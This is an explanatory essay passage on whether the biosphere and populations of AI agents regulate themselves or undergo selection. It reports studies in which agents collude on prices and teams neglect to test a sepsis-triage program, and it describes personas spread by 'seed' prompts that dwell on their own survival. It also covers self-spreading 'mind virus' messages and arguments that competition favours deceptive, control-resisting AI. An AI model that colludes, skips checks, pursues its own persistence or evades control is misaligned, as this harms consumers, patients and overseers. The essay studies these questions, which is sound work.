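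The biosphere is most likely to count as goal-directed under the organizational account. Plants release oxygen, some of which forms the ozone layer, and the layer protects plants on land from harmful ultraviolet light. The layer is a constraint in Mossio and Bich's sense, because it filters sunlight without being used up as a whole, and living things help to produce it. Soils and nutrient cycles link other organisms in similar ways. If enough of these dependences form a closed system, the biosphere maintains itself and has a goal. But Odenbaugh's objection applies here too, since nobody has shown that the system closes. The case is stronger for the planet's chemistry than for its temperature, which weathering might keep within habitable limits without life.

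A biosphere that passed this test would have the goal of maintaining the organization it happened to have, whether or not another would support more life. This differs from the goal that Lovelock and Margulis first proposed. Before oxygen built up, microbes that lived without it had recycled one another's waste for hundreds of millions of years, and a closed system of that kind would also have passed. The biospheres before and after oxygen built up would each have had the goal of maintaining its own organization, like the clear lake and the murky one.

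## Whether groups of AI systems regulate themselves

Nobody can rerun the biosphere or compare it with a copy of itself, but researchers can do both with groups of AI systems. They can also swap a group's members or give the same job to a single system. Most recent experiments use language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions called prompts. An agent is a program that uses such a model to make decisions or carry out tasks. Groups of agents settle into patterns that nobody wrote into them, and some of these patterns recover from disturbance. But a ball in a bowl also returns to its resting place after a push, so researchers need to apply the other tests as well.

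### Prices that return after a cut

Two competing firms can both profit from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members punish anyone who cuts prices. Economists have asked whether pricing software can learn to punish price cuts by itself.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation it kept a table of how well each price had worked. It experimented at random at first, then settled on the prices with the best scores. The team measured the result as:

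index = (average price − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473)

The competitive price here is 1.473, at which neither firm can raise its current profit by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.925. The average index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

The team then switched off learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival also cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 98 per cent of pairs both returned to their earlier prices, after about five rounds on average. This looks like a cartel that punishes a cheat and then forgives it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had interpreted the same pattern this way in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In more than 95 per cent of their cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. After a small cut, both programs also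 lowered their prices further before recovering, and the researchers thought a merely stable system would be unlikely to do this.

The newer experiments count against this interpretation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price, its rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs, and then both returned to their earlier pricing. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same response, although a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned in 70 per cent of trials, though they took about 14 rounds.

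The response also did not protect the high prices against well-planned undercutting. The best plan for undercutting the rival would have raised a program's profits by 17.5 per cent on average, but the programs had stopped experimenting and never found it. The tables could hold a punishment rule, which the team checked by writing two by hand, but training had not produced one.

These pairs show recovery and plasticity, but only as a ball in a bowl does. They also don't recover from a lasting disturbance, which is a harder test. When the team replaced one program with a scripted rival, the average index fell to 0.16, and it did not recover with any scripted rival, even one that always charged the monopoly price.

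### The same prices with and without a regulator

Language models give a more complicated picture. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, and compared the two markets. They measured the rival's reaction as:

response = fall in the rival's next price ÷ size of the forced cut

A response of 1 means a firm matches the cut in full. A firm that cared only about its current profit would still match part of it, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44.

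They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival, one that copied the model's last price and one that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. They then forced one model in each pair to cut its price. Models trained against the copying rival did not respond to the cut, so the model that made it earned more. Models trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, and the model that made it lost money.

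Only the second kind of pair has something like an independent regulator, and nobody trained it to have one. The model learned to match price cuts because doing so was profitable against one particular rival, and matching cuts also enforced high prices among its copies, as a by-product. The effect was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

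Although the matching pair defended its prices, it was also slow to recover, with about 77 per cent of the price cut remaining eight rounds later. The simple programs recovered without defending their prices, so recovery is a poor guide to whether a group contains a regulator.

A group of AI agents can punish a deviation and then return towards its earlier behaviour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes learning agents that punish a price cut for one round and then raise their prices again together. Each matches the other's price and then goes slightly higher, which works only if both do it. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated power producers in one market punished a forced deviation and then returned towards their earlier bids. In another market, they barely reacted, and the deviating producer kept its gain.

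Tran and Yu tested nine language models that had no special training. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight markets. High prices are also harder to sustain with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle on high prices, four took 542, and five did not do so within 1,000 rounds.

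### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of language models can also agree on arbitrary conventions, though the agreement may not last. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) found that agents that met only similar partners could form camps with separate conventions, and that some groups lost a consensus after reaching it.

Much of this work builds on an older experiment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five rounds, but nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested,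 the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round.

The team then added agents that always used a different letter. If there were enough of them, the others switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A convention is like the clear or murky state of a lake, which withstands small disturbances but changes after a large one.

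The groups show limited plasticity, since they reach agreement from many starting points but not always on the same letter. Their regulation works only between partners, and no agent responded to the state of the group, just as no daisy in Daisyworld responds to the planet's average temperature. In one case the team examined closely, an agent switched letters 97 per cent of the time after its first mismatch and kept its letter 99 per cent of the time after a match.

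### Interaction or shared training

Copies of one model may agree because they interact or because they learned the same things in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models in the letter experiment could be repeating a known result, because their training data may describe such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the groups' preferences differ from model to model. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the models' training differs too.

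A better check is to ask agents to choose before they interact. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and the groups settled on A, a convention that came from training. When the choice was between Q and M, agents of one model showed no clear preference at first, picking M 50.8 per cent of the time, yet groups usually settled on M.

The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their experiences. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Training had presumably shaped these reactions, but only interaction could turn them into a convention. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) also checked for built-in preferences, using 2,000 prompts with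 no memory of earlier rounds. Such a check cannot detect a bias like the one towards M, which appears only after agents have a history.

The cleanest control keeps every agent's instructions the same and changes only which agents are grouped together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) did this with groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Each agent's prompt contained a number. All nine members of a group saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other, but the full set of prompts was identical in both. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when their members shared a number and 7.25 when they did not. The total share of requests for the main option hardly changed. The difference therefore came from how the agents were grouped, not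 from any single agent's training or prompt.

In a similar control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing programs from separate training runs, and the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. All the programs had been trained in the same way, so the high prices depended on the paired programs having learned together.

### Where long conversations end

Two copies of the same language model, left to talk to each other, often drift towards the same themes. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, began spiritual or symbolic talk in the first half of the conversation and kept to it. Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 had called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* quotes a description of most conversations moving on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by 30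 turns, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic as saying that the state arose "without intentional training for such behaviors". Models also reached it within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests that gave them a specific task or role, so it attracts conversations from varied starting points. But the fact that a conversation stays in the state doesn't show that it would return after being moved away. To test that, someone would have to change the subject and see whether the conversation went back.

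Much of this pattern seems to come from training. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, conversations between copies of the same model ended similarly even when they began from different random seeds. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests of 200 conversations per model. With the same set-up, changing the model from Claude Sonnet 4 to the later Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most common topic from consciousness (about 72 per cent) to performativity (about 46 per cent).

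A model may not need a partner to reach this kind of state. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found a related state in single models that researchers told to keep attending to their own processing. A direct control would replace one speaker with a recording from another conversation. If the live model still reached the same state, the two copies would not need to respond to each other. The most likely explanation at present is that training gives models a tendency toward this state and repeated feedback moves the conversation to it.

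### Information that only the group carries

Another approach is to measure whether a group carries information that none of its members does. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and *Y* records whether their choices match. One agent's choice reveals nothing about *Y*, but the two choices together determine it. Researchers call this kind of information synergy. For two agents *A* and *B*, they divide up the information as follows:

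information in *A* and *B* about *Y* = redundancy + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergy

Redundancy is what either agent would reveal alone. In the example, the total is one bit and all of it is synergy.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl applied such measures to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that groups without further instructions had strong synergy over time but little coordination. Telling agents to think about the others made the group's behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when agents both worked towards the same goal and took on different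 parts of the task.

Synergy shows that a group is more than a set of unrelated agents, but not that it has a goal. The two agents choosing at random have the maximum possible synergy, but they are not trying to do anything. Riedl's groups had a target and an error signal, as a thermostat does, but the experimenter supplied both.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

A group can also behave in a consistent way that none of its members would choose alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of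 the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

A single agent usually put safety first, but a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often did not. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 1 point with one older model and about 5 with another, and on a second task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

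Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. Each agent did its own part, and none was responsible for the result. The model was the same in both cases, so training alone cannot explain the difference, though dividing the work also meant that each agent dealt with only part of the problem.

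*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a similar failure among agents that served different users. In one environment, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent that served all the users. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

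These teams lacked a regulator, and people could add one. The gap closed when Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety. A team aiming at low safety should have resisted that change, so it would be a mistake to say that these teams had bad goals of their own. In the budget experiment, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when a leader was told to rank jobs by value.

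The table compares the cases:

| Case | Recovery | Plasticity | Independent regulators | Benefit to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pricing programs | From brief changes only | Yes | None found | None beyond the firms' profits |
| Language models that match price cuts | Slow | Not shown | A learned habit, in some runs | None beyond the firms' profits |
| Letter conventions | Unless a committed minority is large enough | Agreement, but not on a fixed letter | Only between partners | None beyond the agents' points |
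| Long conversations | Not shown | Partial | None known | None known |
| Teams without a leader | No sign of it | Not shown | Missing | No, they do worse |

None of these groups clearly has interests of its own. Higher prices benefit the firms, and the agents earn points when their letters match, but neither shows that the group itself is better off.

### Whether nobody designed it

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous collusion as high prices that arise "without explicit human design to collude". In that sense, nobody designed the patterns in the pricing experiments. But people decided what the agents would earn and what they could see and do, and small changes to these decisions can remove the patterns.

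Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two ways of using language models to set prices. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and named one price each round could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own past profits, and only occasionally updated a range of likely prices, moved towards competitive prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that giving the simple programs 200 possible prices instead of 15 cut the index from 0.64 to 0.23.

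The wording of a prompt also affects the prices that AI agents set. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told all their agents to maximize long-run profit. They also warned some agents against harming profitability and told others that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with a rival, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the warning about profitability.

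Nobody specified the pattern, but human choices contributed to it, which matters for responsibility. A firm may not foresee that a harmless-looking prompt will raise prices. But if it notices that the prompt earns more and keeps it for that reason, the high prices are no longer accidental.

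## What lasts in populations of AI systems, and who selects it

When a firm keeps a prompt because that prompt earns more money, the firm has selected it. Selection can also happen without anyone choosing, if some prompts, habits or agents last longer or spread further than others. In Arthur's account of cumulative selection, there are three things to look for: features that vary, states that last longer because of how they vary, and enough memory for later states to build on earlier ones.

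These conditions are easier to check in AI populations than in the biosphere:

| | Biosphere | AI populations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One known | Many, and researchers can start more |
| Copying | No offspring | Operators can copy an agent exactly |
| History | Happened once | Researchers can restart a group from a saved state |
| Outside control | None | Operators can stop, edit or roll back agents |
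| Memory | Genes, dormant cells, refuges | Model parameters, files, web pages, training data |

The objection about a population of one therefore has little force when applied to AI systems, but it is harder to argue that nobody selects among them. People own the computers, so whatever lasts on them lasts because someone kept it or failed to remove it.

Exact copying also removes the errors that supply variation among organisms. Agents that run on the same model differ mainly in their instructions, their stored notes and the other text in their context.

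### Selection inside a model

Arthur argues that training a neural network is itself a form of cumulative selection. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts again and again by the rule:

*s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*

Here *s* stands for the parameters and *L* for the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of each step. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, which makes the parameters vary. Good settings last longer than bad ones because their gradients are shallower, so they change more slowly.

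Suppose a model has one parameter, *s*, and the loss is *s*². The gradient is 2*s*, so each step of gradient descent with step size *η* multiplies *s* by 1 − 2*η*. If *η* is 0.1, a parameter that starts at 10 moves to 8, then to 6.4, and continues towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If *η* is 1.1, each step multiplies *s* by −1.2 and the loss grows. Steps this large undo earlier progress, much as someone trying to open a combination lock gets nowhere if they keep spinning the wheels that are already correct.

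The comparison is loose, because each training step moves towards a lower loss, whereas the wheels of Arthur's lock spin at random. It still helps to separate two processes. Training selects among parameter settings, using a loss that developers chose. Selection among deployed agents would happen after training and favour some agents, prompts or notes over others. A habit that thousands of agents all acquired in training is not evidence of selection among them.

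### Programs that copy themselves

Selection can begin in a population of programs even if nobody scores them. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. Since programs in this language can rewrite themselves and their partners, some eventually copied themselves over whatever they met:

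*S* + *F* → 2*S*

*S* is the self-copying program and *F* is any other program, which serves as raw material. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the team turned off random mutation. In runs of only 128 rounds, which mostly tested whether the random starting programs already included a copier, they took over three times in 1,000. The team concluded that self-copying arises mainly because programs interact and modify themselves.

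A later paper by some of the same researchers corrected this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could spot a self-copying program before it spread. They counted how many programs each method tested, on average, before finding one:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random programs, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
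| Random programs, half of whose characters are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful character | 94,000 |

Well-chosen random guessing therefore finds self-copying programs faster than interaction does. But a self-copying program needs interaction to spread, because it spreads by overwriting other programs. When the team restricted how programs could build on earlier copying, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

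Whether self-copying programs arise also depends on the design of the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write in it by hand was 60 characters long. When they added one to the soup, it often spread quickly. Nobody chose which programs would spread in these experiments, but people set the conditions that determined whether copying could start.

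In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a reward for solving mathematical problems to a population of 524,288 programs. Solving a problem raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 0.3 to as much as 1. This gave programs more opportunities to copy themselves, but they still had to do the copying. The first copiers to spread used all 32 characters of their code for copying, which left no room for mathematics, so the number of problems solved fell. Later copiers needed only a few characters for copying and could also solve problems.

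The early fall in problem-solving was a tendency of the population as a whole, and it went against what the researchers rewarded. However, these programs are far simpler than AI agents, and the simulation let them overwrite one another freely. An operator who saw the copiers spreading could have deleted them.

### Notes and ideas that outlast their authors

*Conversable Complexity (2026)* points out that when agents disappear, information lasts only if it spreads to other agents or stays in the environment. In one case, which began in May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions, and those further ahead left questions and answers for those behind. An agent was typically active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, but its notes stayed online.

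De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits. Agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each option was in what they could see. When the page in front of them and the latest edits elsewhere favoured different wordings, they followed the page 72 per cent of the time. For two competing wordings, A and B, the chance that an agent writes A is:

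*P*(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the share of A on the page, *a* is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and *b* is the chance of writing B when the page shows only A. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05. If half the examples on a page are A, the next agent writes A with probability 0.575. On average, the share of A drifts towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 0.8. The agents' own habits, presumably acquired in training, set this long-run average, while copying lets individual pages stray from it.

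The wiki had variation and memory, but there is little sign that any option spread because it had a useful effect. Models in which agents simply copied what was visible reproduced most of the patterns. Pages attracted new writers by appearing in the latest edits, and among equally visible pages, those with many earlier writers had little advantage over those with a few. This pattern is closer to drift than to selection. A human moderator eventually deleted almost everything.

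A message can affect its own survival by persuading its readers to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this with chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files after each meeting, losing their conversation history. If a message passes to a new agent with probability *p*, each carrier must meet more than 1/*p* agents for the message to keep spreading. When *p* is 16 per cent, each carrier must meet at least seven.

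The researchers used a language model to produce variants and kept those that spread best, rather than waiting for such messages to arise on their own. Even so, the messages changed in ways the researchers had not chosen. One began as advocacy for AI rights and ended mainly as a promise to treat the next agent as real. In some chains, the original ideology faded but the message spread just as well. Selection for being passed on could explain this, but so could agents rewording unfamiliar ideas to be closer to their usual instructions.

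Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and the most advanced models resisted them better, with some exceptions. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, so operators can interrupt this kind of selection with little effort if they know to look for it.

### Personas that spread between users

People can also carry patterns from one AI system to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described chatbots adopting personas, or characters, that shared an interest in spirals, consciousness and their own survival. Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to call up such a persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store enough information to restore a particular one. About half of the seeds Lopez tried produced something similar in ChatGPT 5.

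Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April. Most seemed to start with OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o, soon after an update. Lopez read at least hundreds of Reddit accounts but had no comparison group, so this evidence cannot show how common the personas were. The timing suggests that a change in the model started the increase, though the seeds may have played a part afterwards.

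*Persona Parasitology* argues that an underlying pattern of information spreads, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming its users. The essay predicts that selection will produce distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. It says that if personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

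One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objected that training produces these personas and that they have no reproductive cycle of their own. Another, who had tracked individual cases, reported that only about half were still active by December. A third thought that new cases had largely stopped once ChatGPT 4o was gone. If so, the pattern depended heavily on one model, and the company that withdrew it had more influence on what lasted than any competition among seeds.

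The objection doesn't rule out selection among seed prompts. Training may explain why a model can adopt a persona, but not which prompts people repost. Seeds vary, users can copy the ones that work, and web pages preserve them. To show that selection has improved them, someone would have to trace successive versions of a seed and find that later ones spread better on the same model.

An older persona, Sydney, has outlasted the system in which it first appeared. It emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and Microsoft changed the system within weeks. But Sydney's conversations, and a great deal of writing about them, entered the training data of later models. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) elicited a version of the persona from newer models with the instruction "You are Sydney". One of these models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reproduced Sydney's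 habit of repeating nearly identical phrases.

The Sydney persona is like one of Doolittle's songs, which persist when the singers change. But it has survived in large part because journalists and users found it interesting, and the researchers had to ask for it by name. A persona can persist as a character that models know about without tending to take over their behaviour.

### Who was acting on Moltbook

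Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to let people watch an AI society develop by itself. Its agents founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many statistical patterns also seen in human online communities, such as a small share of very popular posts.

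Human involvement makes these patterns hard to interpret. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for it in the timing of posts, because the software woke most agents at regular intervals of several hours. Li measured irregularity as:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how irregularly an agent posts. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give about 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3, which suggests that a person may have been prompting the agent. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and appeared autonomous, while 54.8 per cent scored above 1 and appeared to be under human influence. None of the six viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous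 agent.

Irregular timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement, since a faulty connection could also cause it. A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because agents could return only after their owners logged them in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular times may be following a person's wishes, because, as *When Agents Talk (2026)* points out, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

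Moltbook offers better evidence of sorting than of agents adapting to one another. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 of its forums over 100 days. Posts within many specialized forums became more alike, although long-standing members did not change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to choose forums that already suited them, and agents whose posts resembled the rest stayed active longer. The forums became more uniform because of which agents joined and remained active.

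This fits selection by survival, since members that differed from the group were more likely to disappear. But an agent may stop posting because its owner loses interest. Posts close to a forum's usual style received more votes, so owners may have kept the agents that seemed popular. *MoltNet (2026)* also found that agents adapted somewhat, posting more after they received many votes and drifting away from their stated personas.

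*Form Without Function (2026)* suggests a way to separate some of these influences. When the platform changed its firm rules, agents' behaviour changed overnight, including how much they posted. Their flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. Both kinds of behaviour can be explained without selection among agents.

### Whether whole economies could serve themselves

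The largest claims about selection concern the firms, governments and markets that use AI. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because developers will produce many different systems, later ones will resemble successful earlier ones, and those that help their users compete will spread. He expects competition to favour systems that gain influence and deceive people, even if nobody wants such systems.

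People choose which systems to keep, so this may look more like dog breeding than natural selection. Hendrycks's answer is that competition restricts their choices, because a firm that rejects an effective but risky system may lose to one that accepts it. Whether this happens depends on how strong the two pressures are. If a trait increases an AI system's numbers by a fraction *g* each month, and operators then remove a fraction *r* of the systems that have it, the trait spreads only if:

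(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) > 1

If the number of carriers grows by 10 per cent a month, removing 5 per cent of them each month slows that growth to 4.5 per cent, and removing 15 per cent makes the number shrink by 6.5 per cent a month.

The commenters on *Persona Parasitology* disagreed about a similar argument. One held that popular models earn money that companies use to build more models like them. Another replied that companies have nothing like a genome to pass on with small changes. Selection can still occur, since Lewontin's recipe requires offspring to resemble their parents but doesn't require genes, though poor copying would limit how much improvement can build up. A greater weakness in Hendrycks's argument is the step from competitive success to selfishness. Customers may prefer systems that obey them, and competition would then spread obedience. He needs evidence that deception or resistance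 to control helps systems spread even when buyers and operators are looking for such behavior.

Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), argued that the danger lies in the process of production rather than in any one AI system. He imagined companies that automate every job, including management, and trade mostly with one another. They grow too fast and become too complicated for people to supervise, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. If one company slows down, others take over its business, so the process continues, much as the nitrogen cycle continues when one species of microbe replaces another.

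The story assumes that companies can prosper without human workers or customers, and that no government can restrain them all. Owners whose AI systems served them faithfully would presumably hear about the danger and want to stop. Critch replies that they face a coordination problem, since an owner who stops alone only loses business to the rest. This is the free-rider problem again, except that companies, unlike microbes, can agree on rules and governments can enforce them.

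On the organizational account, automated companies that maintained all of one another's machines, power supplies and software might form a closed system with self-maintenance as a goal. Today's AI industry depends on people for all three, so at most the people and machines together form such a system.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over society even if AI systems are not selfish and there is no sudden loss of control. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and this dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles. The changes can also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

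People's votes, property and AI advisers may not be enough to defend their interests, because these protections rest on institutions that may come to depend less on people. *Persona Parasitology* makes a parallel point about ideas. A pattern that needs human users to spread may spread less if it leaves them unable to function, but this limit disappears if it can spread directly between AI systems.

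Kulveit and colleagues argue that a restraint could weaken, which is easier to support than the claim that a new goal will arise. An economy could stop serving people without starting to promote its own survival, just as microbes' waste can make a planet less habitable without benefiting the biosphere.

### How to detect a tendency that nobody chose

Researchers could look for selection among deployed agents by starting 100 groups with identical models and instructions. Each group would begin with equal numbers of two kinds of note, and a program would delete old notes at random so that nobody's preferences affected which ones lasted. The researchers would also show single agents different mixtures of notes and measure how often they wrote each kind. They could then use the copying formula to predict how common each kind would become if agents only copied what they saw and followed their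 own habits.

If one kind of note became much more common than predicted in most of the groups, the cause might be its effect on the group, such as leading agents to write more notes. If so, blocking that effect should remove the advantage. The researchers could also reward agents for avoiding the successful kind of note. If it still spread, as the early copiers did in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, the operators' reward could not explain its success.

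Such a result would show that selection had occurred, but not that the group had a goal. To show a goal, the researchers would have to delete the successful notes from most agents' files and see whether the group restored them, and whether it found another way to do so when the usual one was blocked. They would also need to repeat the test with other models, since a group might restore a pattern only because every member had learned it in training.
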